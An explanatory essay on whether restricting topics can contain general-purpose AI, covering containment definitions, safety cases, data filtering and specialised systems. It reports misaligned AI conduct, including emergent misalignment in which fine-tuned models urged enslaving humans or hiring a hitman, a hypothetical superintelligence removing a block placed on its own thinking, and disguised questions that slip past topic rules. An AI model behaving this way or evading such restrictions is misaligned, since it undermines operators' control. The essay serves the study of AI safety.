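# Can a general-purpose AI be contained by restricting the topics it may address?

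## What containment means and what could be restricted

A general-purpose AI system can perform, or learn to perform, a wide variety of tasks across unrelated subjects. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a familiar example. The same model can draft contracts, fix software and explain organic chemistry. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an assessment that more than 100 independent experts helped guide, contrasts such systems with models limited to one function.

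Containment is any measure that stops an AI system from affecting the world in ways its operators have not allowed. Researchers were writing about it well before language models became useful, mostly about future machines that would outthink any person. People often conflate two kinds of limit in these discussions. Causal control limits the means by which a system can affect the world, such as networks, tools, machines and people. A topic restriction limits the subjects a system may discuss, know about or be skilled in.

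A drug company could acquire a general-purpose model and permit it to work only on designing cancer drugs. Chemists would use the model to identify molecules that might block a protein tumours need, and the company would make and test the best candidates. The same model could write a novel or look for security flaws in a bank's software, but the company would not allow those uses. This arrangement looks safe because discussing tumours seems harmless, and the same kind of restriction might seem to work for far more capable systems.

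Can this kind of topic restriction contain a general-purpose AI system? If the worry is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, does any protection come from limiting the subjects the system may address or from limiting what it can reach?

### Confinement, containment and methods of control

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes confinement from containment in its glossary. The paper is about artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. *Confinement* means restrictions that designers build into the AI system itself to limit what it can do to its surroundings. The system includes hardware such as cameras, screens and robot arms, so both a metal box that blocks the machine's radio emissions and code that prevents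 it from moving physical objects are confinement. *Containment* includes confinement and also measures in the rest of the world, such as AI enforcement, in which other AIs hold the dangerous one in check. By the same reasoning, a law that forbade the drug company to connect its model to a laboratory robot would be containment but not confinement, because it would not change the model itself.

Both definitions set a high threshold. A measure qualifies only if it keeps the AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase that Barrett and Baum take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an advantage large enough to permit complete world domination. The sense of containment given at the start is wider, and also covers a system that copies a customer database it had no permission to open. The wider sense suits present systems, whose failures people can observe. But a measure that reliably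 stops small trespasses may not contain a superintelligence, and evidence about small trespasses does not automatically apply to a superintelligence.

Barrett and Baum's fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine for a disaster to happen, shows why someone might rely on containment. In their tree, a catastrophe requires all six of these conditions: superintelligence is reachable through self-improvement, someone builds the AI that starts the process, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting. Successful containment would therefore prevent the catastrophe even if the AI's goals were terrible. But both the narrow and the wide definitions of containment concern effects rather than subjects, so a topic restriction counts as containment only to the extent that it limits what the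 system can bring about.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had earlier sorted methods for controlling an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Its physical branch covers the machine's direct means of acting, and its epistemic branch covers what the machine can find out or understand. Motivational control works on the AI's goals. Checks and balances remove the need to trust a single AI, for instance by having several check one another. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Barrett and Baum count the oracle design as a form of confinement.

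Causal control corresponds fairly well to the physical branch of the 2012 scheme, but topic restriction does not fit into a single category. Keeping a subject away from the system is epistemic capability control, whereas training the system to decline questions about that subject changes its dispositions, which is closer to motivational control. A system that knows nothing about explosives may still be badly disposed, and a scrupulous system may know everything about them.

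### Four ways to restrict a topic

A rule limiting an AI to the topic of cancer drugs could restrict the questions people may ask, the answers the system gives, what it knows, or what it is good at.

A rule about questions is the easiest to write. The company tells its staff and the model that only questions about cancer drugs are allowed. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a rule works using the method businesses commonly use, written instructions that the model receives before any user's question. The researchers turned each of 20 open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) into 21 single-purpose assistants. The instructions set out the assistant's role, what it should handle, what it must refuse, and how to resist attempts to persuade it to break these rules. The researchers then asked the assistants factual questions from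 unrelated fields, once plainly and once in disguise. Another language model wrote the disguised versions, making each question look like part of the assistant's job without changing its content. For the drug company's assistant, an algebra problem might be presented as a dosing calculation.

Models refused far fewer off-topic questions when the questions were disguised. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the disguised ones, and for Llama-3.3 the figures were 69.73% and 4.21%. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model did much better on disguised questions, refusing 76.44%, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. These numbers come from models available in 2025, and most of the off-topic material was ordinary textbook material, so they measure whether a model keeps to a boundary and are weak evidence about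 danger. They still illustrate a difficulty with any rule about questions, because somebody or something has to recognise what a question is about.

An output restriction is a rule about answers. It blocks certain answers but leaves the system's abilities intact, either because developers have trained the system to refuse or because a separate filter inspects its output. This can catch things that a rule about questions would miss. For example, a chemist might legitimately ask why a candidate drug is toxic, and a rule about questions would allow it, but a full answer might amount to advice on making something more toxic.

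Knowledge removal restricts what the system knows by keeping a subject out of the training data or erasing it afterwards. The company might want a model that knows nothing about computer security or military history. Unlike a filter, removal would leave nothing for a clever questioner to extract, provided that it worked and that the model could not reconstruct the subject from what remained. The company would also have to decide how much to remove, since a drug designer can hardly do without toxicology or programming.

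Restricting what the system is good at goes further still. It calls for a specialised system, built to be competent in one subject and weak elsewhere. Lack of knowledge is easy to confuse with lack of skill. Someone who knows no law may be able to learn it in a year, and a general system with a gap in its knowledge is in much the same position, whereas a specialised system would also be poor at learning the law. For the drug company, it might look more like a program that scores molecules than a chatbot. Strictly speaking, it would no longer be a general-purpose system, so this proposal amounts to building something else (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss oracles limited to one domain).

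### Four ways to control effects

Causal control restricts channels rather than subject matter. A channel is any route by which a system's activity can change something outside it, including network cables and text that a person reads.

Isolation cuts as many channels as possible. The drug company would run its model on a computer in a locked room, with no network connection or link to other machines. Barrett and Baum mention the extreme option of keeping an AI completely disconnected from the world, for example while someone tests whether it is safe. The company can't get drug designs from a model that nobody ever communicates with, so in practice some channel stays open.

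Limits on tools govern what the system can operate. The company could let the model simulate how a molecule fits a protein, but not order chemicals or control a synthesis robot. Any physical step the model proposed would then have to go through a person.

Limits on the answer channel govern how much the system can convey, in what form and to whom. For example, the company could accept only a ranked list of molecules from its model, drawn from an existing catalogue, with no explanation attached. This resembles an output restriction, but an output restriction depends on what the answer is about. A system limited to replying yes or no could still be free to address any subject.

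Shutdown is the power to stop the system once it is running. The drug company needs a switch that works even in the middle of a task, and a member of staff who notices when there is a reason to use it.

Restrictions on topics and restrictions on access can be applied separately. A model under the strictest topic restriction might still hold the password to the company's email server, and an isolated model might be free to discuss any subject with chemists.

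### Misuse and loss of control

Whether a restriction works depends on whether it has to stop a person or the AI system itself. Misuse is harm done by a person with the system's help. Loss of control occurs when a system does harm by pursuing aims its operators did not intend and cannot stop. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report treats malicious use as its own category and puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. In its account of the same report, ASIS International, a body for security professionals, describes loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control.

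*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment in this sense includes loss of control but is broader. The paper separates the two because their remedies differ. Against misuse, it lists training the model to refuse harmful requests, suppressing dangerous capabilities, monitoring, and restricting access to vetted users. Against misalignment, it proposes first trying to train a model without bad aims and then, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider by limiting its access and monitoring its behaviour. The measures closest to topic restrictions, refusal training and capability suppression, appear as defences against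 misuse.

The cancer-drug example illustrates the difference. If one of the chemists wants to make a poison, a model that declines to discuss poisons hinders that chemist, but a locked room with no network does not, because the chemist is inside it reading the answers. If instead the chemists are honest and the model has aims of its own, the locked room at least takes away some of the model's means of pursuing them. A trained refusal is a safeguard that relies on the model to carry it out, and the model is now the adversary. A separate filter would not rely on the model, though it would still have to recognise the harmful answer.

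Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own parameters. Measures against one threat can also increase the other, since a perfectly obedient system would obey even someone with terrible intentions. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making an AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think this trade-off is avoidable in principle.

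### The same distinction in safety engineering

Developers increasingly have to say which kind of limit they rely on because of safety cases, a practice borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might give. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause unacceptable harm. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it, so the argument depends on those measures as well as on the AI. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI consistently behaves well, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of other AIs that have proved credible. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to rest on inability arguments, which would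 stop working as systems crossed successive dangerous thresholds.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and divides claims about limits on capability into two types. *Control-based* claims rest on restrictions that designers impose from outside, such as blocking internet access, allowing only approved tools, preventing the system from sending commands to industrial equipment, or limiting it to text. *Intrinsic* claims rest on the system's own inability or refusal, as when a developer asserts that it cannot retrieve or deduce anything beyond an approved body of knowledge. This example is a demanding claim because it covers what the system could work out as well as what it has stored. A claim about refusal is intrinsic if training produced the refusal and control-based if a filter or other wrapper enforces it.

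This is useful, but it groups inability with refusal, and the difference between them matters a great deal here. A model that refuses to discuss computer security may be excellent at it. Clymer and colleagues' categories separate the two more cleanly, since dependable refusal by a capable model would fall under trustworthiness.

If the drug company announced that its model "cannot" discuss anything but cancer drugs, an inspector would have to ask what prevents it from doing so. With an external filter, the inspector would examine the filter and whether anyone could bypass it. Lee and colleagues' sample control argument also requires that nobody steal the model's parameters or modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities. If the model was trained to refuse, the natural test is to attack it with disguised questions. If the company claimed that the model lacked the ability,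 the inspector would have to show that the skill was absent, even under retraining or prompting that might bring it back.

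## Can an AI be skilled in one subject and not in others?

The inspector would have less to do if the drug company's system had only ever been good at designing drugs. A disguised question could not bring out hacking or persuasion skills the system lacked, so the company would not need to rely on a filter or a trained refusal. Whether anyone can build such a system depends on how far skill in one subject carries over into others. Some people think it carries over so readily that building one is impossible.

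### The argument from shared skills

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that the algorithms training finds most easily for problems people want solved will also work on problems people would rather leave unsolved. For example, he writes, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

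Training adjusts the numbers inside a system until it does well on examples. Even if a system learns to drive using only red cars, training does not favour a method that depends on red paint, because steering and braking work the same way in a car of any colour. A designer could add a rule that stops the car if it is blue, but like any output restriction, this would leave the system's ability to drive blue cars in place.

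Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in their 2012 paper on oracles that subjects involving people may be "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need the full range of human abilities to master them. Election forecasting is a plausible example, since a good forecaster has to understand wages, rumours, old loyalties and how rain affects turnout. A system that mastered all this would be unlikely to be weak in other subjects. But the three researchers also conceded that an oracle limited to narrow technical questions would be relatively safe if someone could verify the limit.

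How much of this applies to cancer drugs depends on how much of the work the company gives the AI. The concession about technical questions covers predicting whether a molecule fits into a pocket on the surface of a protein, which is physics and chemistry. It probably doesn't cover deciding which patients to recruit for a trial, or working out from doctors' notes whether a drug made people depressed, because those tasks involve people and might well be AI-complete.

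The car example also makes the argument look stronger than it is. A car's colour has no bearing on how to drive it, so any competent method ignores colour, but most subjects differ in more important ways. Drugs and poisons are nearly as alike as red and blue cars, because a model that predicts how strongly a molecule will bind to a human enzyme is useful for both healing and harming. Drug design and writing fraudulent emails have much less in common. How far a skill spreads is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky's entry on the cars cites no experiment.

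### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on requests it had not seen before.

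The researchers then asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. These answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and advice to a user fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

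Betley and colleagues did not find similar behaviour in models trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests. The effect was also absent when the training data contained the same insecure code but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The code was the same in both cases, so skill at writing flawed code cannot explain the effect. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent during training made the difference.

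These results are about what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. GPT-4o could presumably write a sentence about hitmen before the fine-tuning, which changed when it did so. Nobody found that learning to write bad code had made the model better at medicine or politics. The experiment therefore does not test the claim about red and blue cars, but it undermines the assumption that training in one subject leaves behaviour in every other subject unchanged. The drug company would be making this assumption if it fine-tuned a general model on its toxicology records and tested only its chemistry.

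Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But some attempts have mostly failed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes, and another study in which the rate was well under 1%.

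The effect also depends on details that have little to do with the subject taught. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports significant drops in misalignment when the researchers changed the format of the training data from requests for advice to coding, or vice versa. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

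The way harmful material is presented can affect a model's behaviour even without training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers showed a model eight pieces of bad financial advice and then asked it other questions. When the advice appeared as examples of the assistant's own replies, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same advice appeared as documents. The results for bad sports advice were similar, at 33.8% and 1.0%. Exposure to a harmful subject was evidently not enough to change the model's behaviour, which fits the idea that the model picks up a role from the examples.

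Misalignment is also hard to measure, because a model damaged by training may give alarming answers out of incompetence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports earlier findings that the usual score changes substantially when different judges mark the same answers, and that it does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. The paper's benchmark therefore measures capability and coherence as well as eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

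Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closest to testing something like Yudkowsky's idea about what optimisation finds most easily. They varied the learning schedule, hoping that the model would learn the narrow task equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong examples of this. The result is some evidence that the broad change was easier to find, though they tried only one narrow task and a different method might succeed. The same may or may not be true of skills.

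### Systems that are superhuman in one field

Systems built for one purpose provide better evidence about skills. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very good at a problem that occupied biologists for decades, but it can't write a letter. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He adds that a top chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but will not generally do anything except play chess.

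Another example from Yudkowsky's own list is AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, which surpassed everything humans knew about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that AI will not stop at the human level, but AlphaZero's superhuman skill at Go also brought no skill at anything else. The same learning program mastered chess only after separate training. The learning method was therefore fairly general, but each trained player could play only one game. Yudkowsky's sentence about algorithms could refer to learning methods or to trained systems, and it is much more plausible as a claim about learning methods.

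Aguirre attributes the breadth of language models' abilities to the text they learn to predict, which contains the products of many different tasks. Knowing some mathematics helps a model predict the next line of a proof, and knowing something about people helps it predict the next line of a quarrel. A system trained only to predict the shapes of proteins does not gain this breadth, however good it becomes at that task.

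Within their fields, though, specialised systems behave just as Yudkowsky would expect. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins should work on a toxin as well as on an enzyme that a tumour needs, because the same physics governs both. Training it only on helpful proteins is unlikely to make it superb at those and useless at harmful ones. A company can limit a program's skill to proteins, but to separate good proteins from bad ones it needs some method other than selecting the training data.

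A field can also require broader knowledge than it seems to. Aguirre gives the example of driving. Relatively small systems can drive fairly reliably, but reaching the reliability that a safety-critical task requires takes extensive knowledge of the world. A ball rolling into the road matters mainly because a child may be running after it, and knowing this is not a driving skill in any ordinary sense. The drug company could face a similar problem if it began with a program that scored molecules and then wanted one it could trust to choose which molecule to give to patients.

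General models provide weaker evidence that an AI can be skilled in one subject and not in others. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 could answer difficult graduate-level science questions but could not reliably play noughts and crosses, even after someone explained the strategy. It also did worse than its less specialised predecessor, GPT-4o, on some language tests. People's abilities are uneven too. Someone with dyscalculia struggles with arithmetic but may be able in other subjects, although people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But nobody designed these gaps in language models, and such gaps tend to close within a model generation or two. The company could not base a safety case on them, because its supplier was trying to fix them.

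### Separating the ability to learn from what is learned

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2015) proposed a way to deliberately design gaps in what an AI system knows, even if the system is superintelligent. He considered a situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, their workings are opaque, people will inevitably use them anyway, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. His proposal relies on a distinction between the ability to learn and competence. Infants have almost no competence, but people consider them intelligent because they can learn. A superintelligent learner could likewise know almost nothing.

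The procedure begins with distillation, in which an AI that can improve other AIs is given the task of producing the most compact system that can still learn. MDL stands for *minimum description length*, a measure of how much information it takes to specify something. Let L(s) be the length of the description of a system s, and P(s) its performance on a set of tests after a course of teaching. The AI looks for the system with the smallest L(s) among those whose P(s) is high enough. Because the tests come after the teaching, storing facts that the teaching will supply increases L(s) without improving P(s).

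This pressure would remove vocabulary, for example. Even a very intelligent system can't deduce the words of Chinese without some contact with Chinese, and a dictionary is bulky and easy to supply later. Drexler thought the same pressure would tend to remove plans, since a specific plan for acting on the outside world has to contain a lot of information about that world. A hostile system might hide its plans inside structures it needed for learning. Drexler replied that the distilling AI could build new, compact structures that did the same job, so nobody would have to understand the old ones before throwing them away.

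(Engineers now often use "distillation" for training a small model to imitate a large one. That kind of distillation is meant to preserve much of what the large model knows, so it is close to the opposite of what Drexler wanted.)

After distillation, separate copies of the empty learner specialise by each studying a restricted set of subjects, which Drexler calls *knowledge metering*. One copy might learn enough structural mechanics and aerodynamics to design a hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about politics or human language. A second round of distillation could then remove its ability to learn, so that it could do its job but not learn another. The operators could also restart each specialist from a saved copy before every task, so that it would carry nothing over from the last one. These steps matter because a specialist that could still learn might soon learn the subjects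 it was meant not to know.

A single specialist is not very useful, so the last step is to combine several. Drexler describes an engineering system built this way. One program chats and sketches with users to turn their wishes into diagrams and tables, and another turns those into a formal description of the task. Further specialists generate designs and test them in simulation. A curator stores the good designs in a catalogue, so the system can improve with experience in this one field. Only the first program deals with users, and it does none of the engineering.

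The drug company could copy this arrangement. A chemist would describe the protein and the side effects to avoid, but the designers would receive only shapes, charges and limits on toxicity. The designers might be far better than any human at finding molecules without knowing that chemists exist.

Drexler's paper contains no experiments. The scheme depends on judging what a very intelligent system could infer from the information it receives, which Drexler admits is sometimes easy and sometimes extraordinarily hard. A system could learn a good deal about human bodies from a catalogue of human drug targets, and a superhuman learner might draw conclusions that no chemist had anticipated. The 2012 condition about verifying the limit would be difficult to meet here, even though the questions are technical.

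The specialists might also become dangerous in combination. Drexler himself says that people could combine modules into a system whose superintelligent capabilities were "effectively unconstrained". He adds that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum of working out means to an end. The argument from shared skills probably weakens the case for specialists most here. Skill in chemistry may not carry over to politics, but the ability to find steps that lead to a goal could be useful in any subject, and every good designer has some of it.

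In 2019 Drexler developed these ideas into an account of what he called Comprehensive AI Services. General ability belongs to a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones, and no single agent needs to have all of it. Human economies already work like this. No individual can make a modern aircraft, and knowing how to make one part doesn't give anyone the power to take over the world.

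But a collection of specialists can also act as one agent. If people decide which tasks to set and check what passes between the services, the collection has no aims beyond theirs. If the company adds a program that divides up large goals, hands the pieces to specialists and retries whatever fails, it has rebuilt most of a general agent out of narrow parts. Each part might still pass inspection, because whether the collection acts as one agent depends on how the parts connect, which is a matter of causal control.

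### Keeping dangerous abilities from combining

Some proposals accept that a system may be strong in several abilities but try to rule out certain combinations. One of these, *bounded AI*, treats each ability as a dimension and looks for a region in which a system is good enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence, but too weak in other respects to have large effects that nobody can interrupt. A drug-research model might need advanced chemistry but no knowledge of politics. If its designers were unsure of the limits on its abilities, they would also need a reliable way to stop it in time.

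Bounded AI depends on the conjecture that such a region exists and is large enough to be useful. AlphaFold is an encouraging example, since it is valuable to biologists and could not end civilisation by itself. The conjecture is less plausible in fields such as medical research, where the skills that do good are hard to separate from the skills that do harm. Bounded AI also requires people to know a field well enough to say which effects are acceptable. This excludes some of the work they would most like to hand over, such as research on making AI safe, because they understand too little about it to set the bounds.

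A model's abilities change when it is part of a larger system with software tools, other models or a loop that lets it try again. Establishing almost any limit on its abilities therefore requires examining the whole system.

Aguirre makes a simpler proposal, based on the three properties by which he defines artificial general intelligence: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants to avoid the danger posed by systems that score highly on all three. With suitable care, he would permit self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and very capable models that only answer questions, which are general but passive. He wants the law to hold developers strictly liable, whether or not they were negligent, for systems that score highly on all three, with lighter treatment for systems that demonstrably lack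 one.

He adds a limit on computation as a backstop, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total for everything that goes into a model's output, and 10^20 operations a second while it runs. An inspector could measure this computation but would learn little from it about which subjects the system is skilled in. A narrow system far below the limit could still be excellent at something harmful.

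Under Aguirre's scheme, the drug company could give up breadth by buying a narrow model that designs molecules. Or it could give up independence by keeping its general model and having it answer only when a chemist asks, with no power to act on its own. The second option leaves the model just as skilled at computer security and protects only by limiting what the model can do, so it amounts to causal control. It is also easier to verify, because a missing connection to the laboratory robot can be checked by looking, whereas a lack of breadth has to be shown one ability at a time.

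Aguirre acknowledges that intelligence, generality and autonomy are hard to keep apart. He writes that pushing one of them very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to create a highly general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. This is a more careful form of the argument from shared skills. It doesn't require that a system good at one thing be good at everything, but it suggests that a company making its system much more intelligent may also make it more general or autonomous without intending to.

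Aguirre also allows for composite systems in which only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. Each component falls well short of that, and humans can follow what passes between the components. Like Drexler's scheme, this relies on people keeping control of the connections. Aguirre wants a stated probability of failure, with a reason to believe the number, as in other safety-critical industries. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply such guarantees, but admits that it currently works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

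### Danger inside the permitted subject

A specialised system may still do serious harm within its own field. A program skilled only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very widely, and one that knew only virology could help design a dangerous virus. Aguirre acknowledges this in his licensing plan, saying that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

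The same difficulty arises with cancer drugs, though they are a less alarming subject than viruses. Many drugs that kill tumour cells are poisons that doctors give in careful doses. To find molecules that kill tumour cells and spare healthy ones, a system would have to be good at predicting what kills cells. If a chemist reversed the score for damage to healthy tissue, so that damage counted in a molecule's favour, the system might search for poisons as competently as it had searched for medicines. It would not need aims of its own to do this. Specialisation limits misuse in other subjects but does little to reduce misuse within the system's own subject.

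Specialisation gives more protection against loss of control. An AI that was skilled at one kind of chemistry but bad at persuasion, hacking and strategy could not easily resist people who wanted to switch it off. It might also be easier to predict and correct, and it could be about as useful for curing cancer as a system with all those other skills. This is a good reason to prefer specialised systems for tasks they can do, even if nobody can prove that every unwanted skill is absent.

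### Why people still buy general systems

There are commercial reasons to think specialised systems will often work well enough. Developers can put all their effort into one function, and a system that does only one thing can be smaller and cheaper to run. Human economies already depend on the division of labour, and it should be easier to optimise a machine for one task than to optimise a person. Aguirre observes that the cost of running large models is already pushing companies towards smaller, more specialised ones.

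Generalists also have familiar advantages. A specialist may be useless when the task changes, and somebody has to coordinate the specialists. Storing and maintaining twenty systems can cost more than maintaining one. Employers pay well for people who can move between subjects, such as a chief executive or a good personal assistant. The drug company might start with a system that designs molecules and soon want one that can also read the patents, deal with suppliers and explain to the board why the last drug candidate failed.

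Some tasks may also have too little data to train a specialist directly. Few companies have designed a railway network, so it would be hard to collect enough examples to teach a system that job from nothing. The practical approach is to train a model on a large amount of general material and then adapt it. Aguirre suggests spending half of a computing budget on general training and the rest on raising the model to a superhuman level in one field. A company that did this for drug design would get an outstanding drug designer with near-human general abilities. It would probably be an excellent product, but it would still raise all the questions about restricting a general system.

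Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the hardest tasks require generalisation well beyond anything in training. He says it would be too expensive to let a system fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so a system that succeeded would need abilities that carried over from cheaper problems. If he is right, specialised systems will be inadequate for the tasks people most want help with. The argument could hold for nanotechnology but not for cancer drugs, since chemists can test enormous numbers of molecules in simulation and quite a few in the laboratory. He also doubts that a safe but limited system would help much when other developers are building unlimited ones. This argument concerns competition and does not depend on whether skills carry over between subjects.

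### Whether a specialised system answers the question

The argument about red and blue cars shows that dividing a field's problems into approved and forbidden ones will not usually produce a system that can solve only the approved ones. It also shows that no one can expect a general model to lose its other abilities when told to work on cancer drugs. But it does not show that every skilled system becomes skilled at everything. AlphaFold and the game-playing programs are clear counterexamples, at least in fields where a system can learn without learning about people.

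So the drug company can probably have a system skilled in one subject, if the subject is technical and the company builds or buys the system for that purpose. It would then not need to contain a general-purpose AI, because it would not be using one. This might be its most sensible option, but it does not help a company that has already bought a general model and hopes that a rule about topics will make the model safe.

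A company that uses only specialised systems may still depend on a general one to make them. Drexler's procedure starts with an AI that can build AIs more intelligent than itself, and this AI does the distilling. He assumes that the ability to improve AI will arrive before AI becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can return to an earlier saved version and develop the ability again more safely. If neither is true, someone has to contain the system that makes the specialists, which would be a general system that can build other AIs.

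## Can knowledge of a subject be kept out of a general system?

A developer who needs a general system could still try to keep it ignorant of particular subjects. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an ambitious version, in which an AI does not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only crudely. Ideally the AI would also not want to model it better, so the limit would survive if the AI examined and revised itself. One possible use is to stop an AI from modelling human minds in detail, partly so that it can't manipulate its programmers.

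### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. This is difficult because most facts are connected to many others. The contents of the basement affect your electricity bill, the smell on the stairs and what you buy at the hardware shop. An AI under pressure to predict all of these might develop something that did the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one.

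His other example is a very good mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. Suppose a developer deletes only the fact that it isn't. The mathematician can still add up the digits and get 9. Since 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of 9, 333 leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits does. The mathematician can therefore work out that 9 divides 333, so 333 is not prime.

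The developer might then forbid adding the digits of 333. But someone will eventually ask for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), which is 300 + 30 + 3, and the answer shows that 3 divides 333. If the developer blocks that multiplication too, the mathematician can count up in threes from 330. Each new ban removes a piece of ordinary arithmetic and makes the mathematician less capable.

Yudkowsky concedes that practical exclusions may not have to be this strict. Someone who wants an AI not to model people in too much detail has a purpose in mind, and partial ignorance may be enough to serve it. That purpose might not require the AI to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded subject.

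A forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that an exclusion might not last even if it could be built. Yudkowsky had suggested preventing an early, limited superintelligence from thinking about very distant superintelligences at all, because it could fall under their influence merely by reasoning about them. In the post's scenario, such a system begins to wonder whether its apparent creators are its real ones. It notices a blank whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences, and suspects that one of them put the blank there. Because it cares about its real creators, it feels obliged to remove the block.

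The post concludes that making the system resistant to this kind of exploitation would be easier. But it acknowledges that it has no method for doing so and relies on a single scenario, so the comparison is between two unsolved problems. The scenario does show how a capable system, even one with good goals, might come to treat a gap in its own thinking as evidence of tampering, which matters most if the system can rewrite itself.

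### Filtering the training data

Experiments so far have tested the weaker kind of exclusion that Yudkowsky thought might be enough. The most direct method is data filtering, which removes text about a subject before training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep biology relevant to biological weapons out of language models, using fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and a program searched the training data for them. The strictest filter discarded every document this search flagged, about 8% of those in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A gentler version sent the flagged documents from the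 final phase to a classifier, a small model trained to judge what a text is about, and discarded only about 5% of that phase's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no noticeable loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

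They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think obtaining good training material would be harder. The relatively harmless dataset they used and its companion tests had cost their creators more than $200,000.

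Anthropic found a smaller effect when it removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, and general abilities showed no significant drop. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was small to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about a model with thorough knowledge of the subject.

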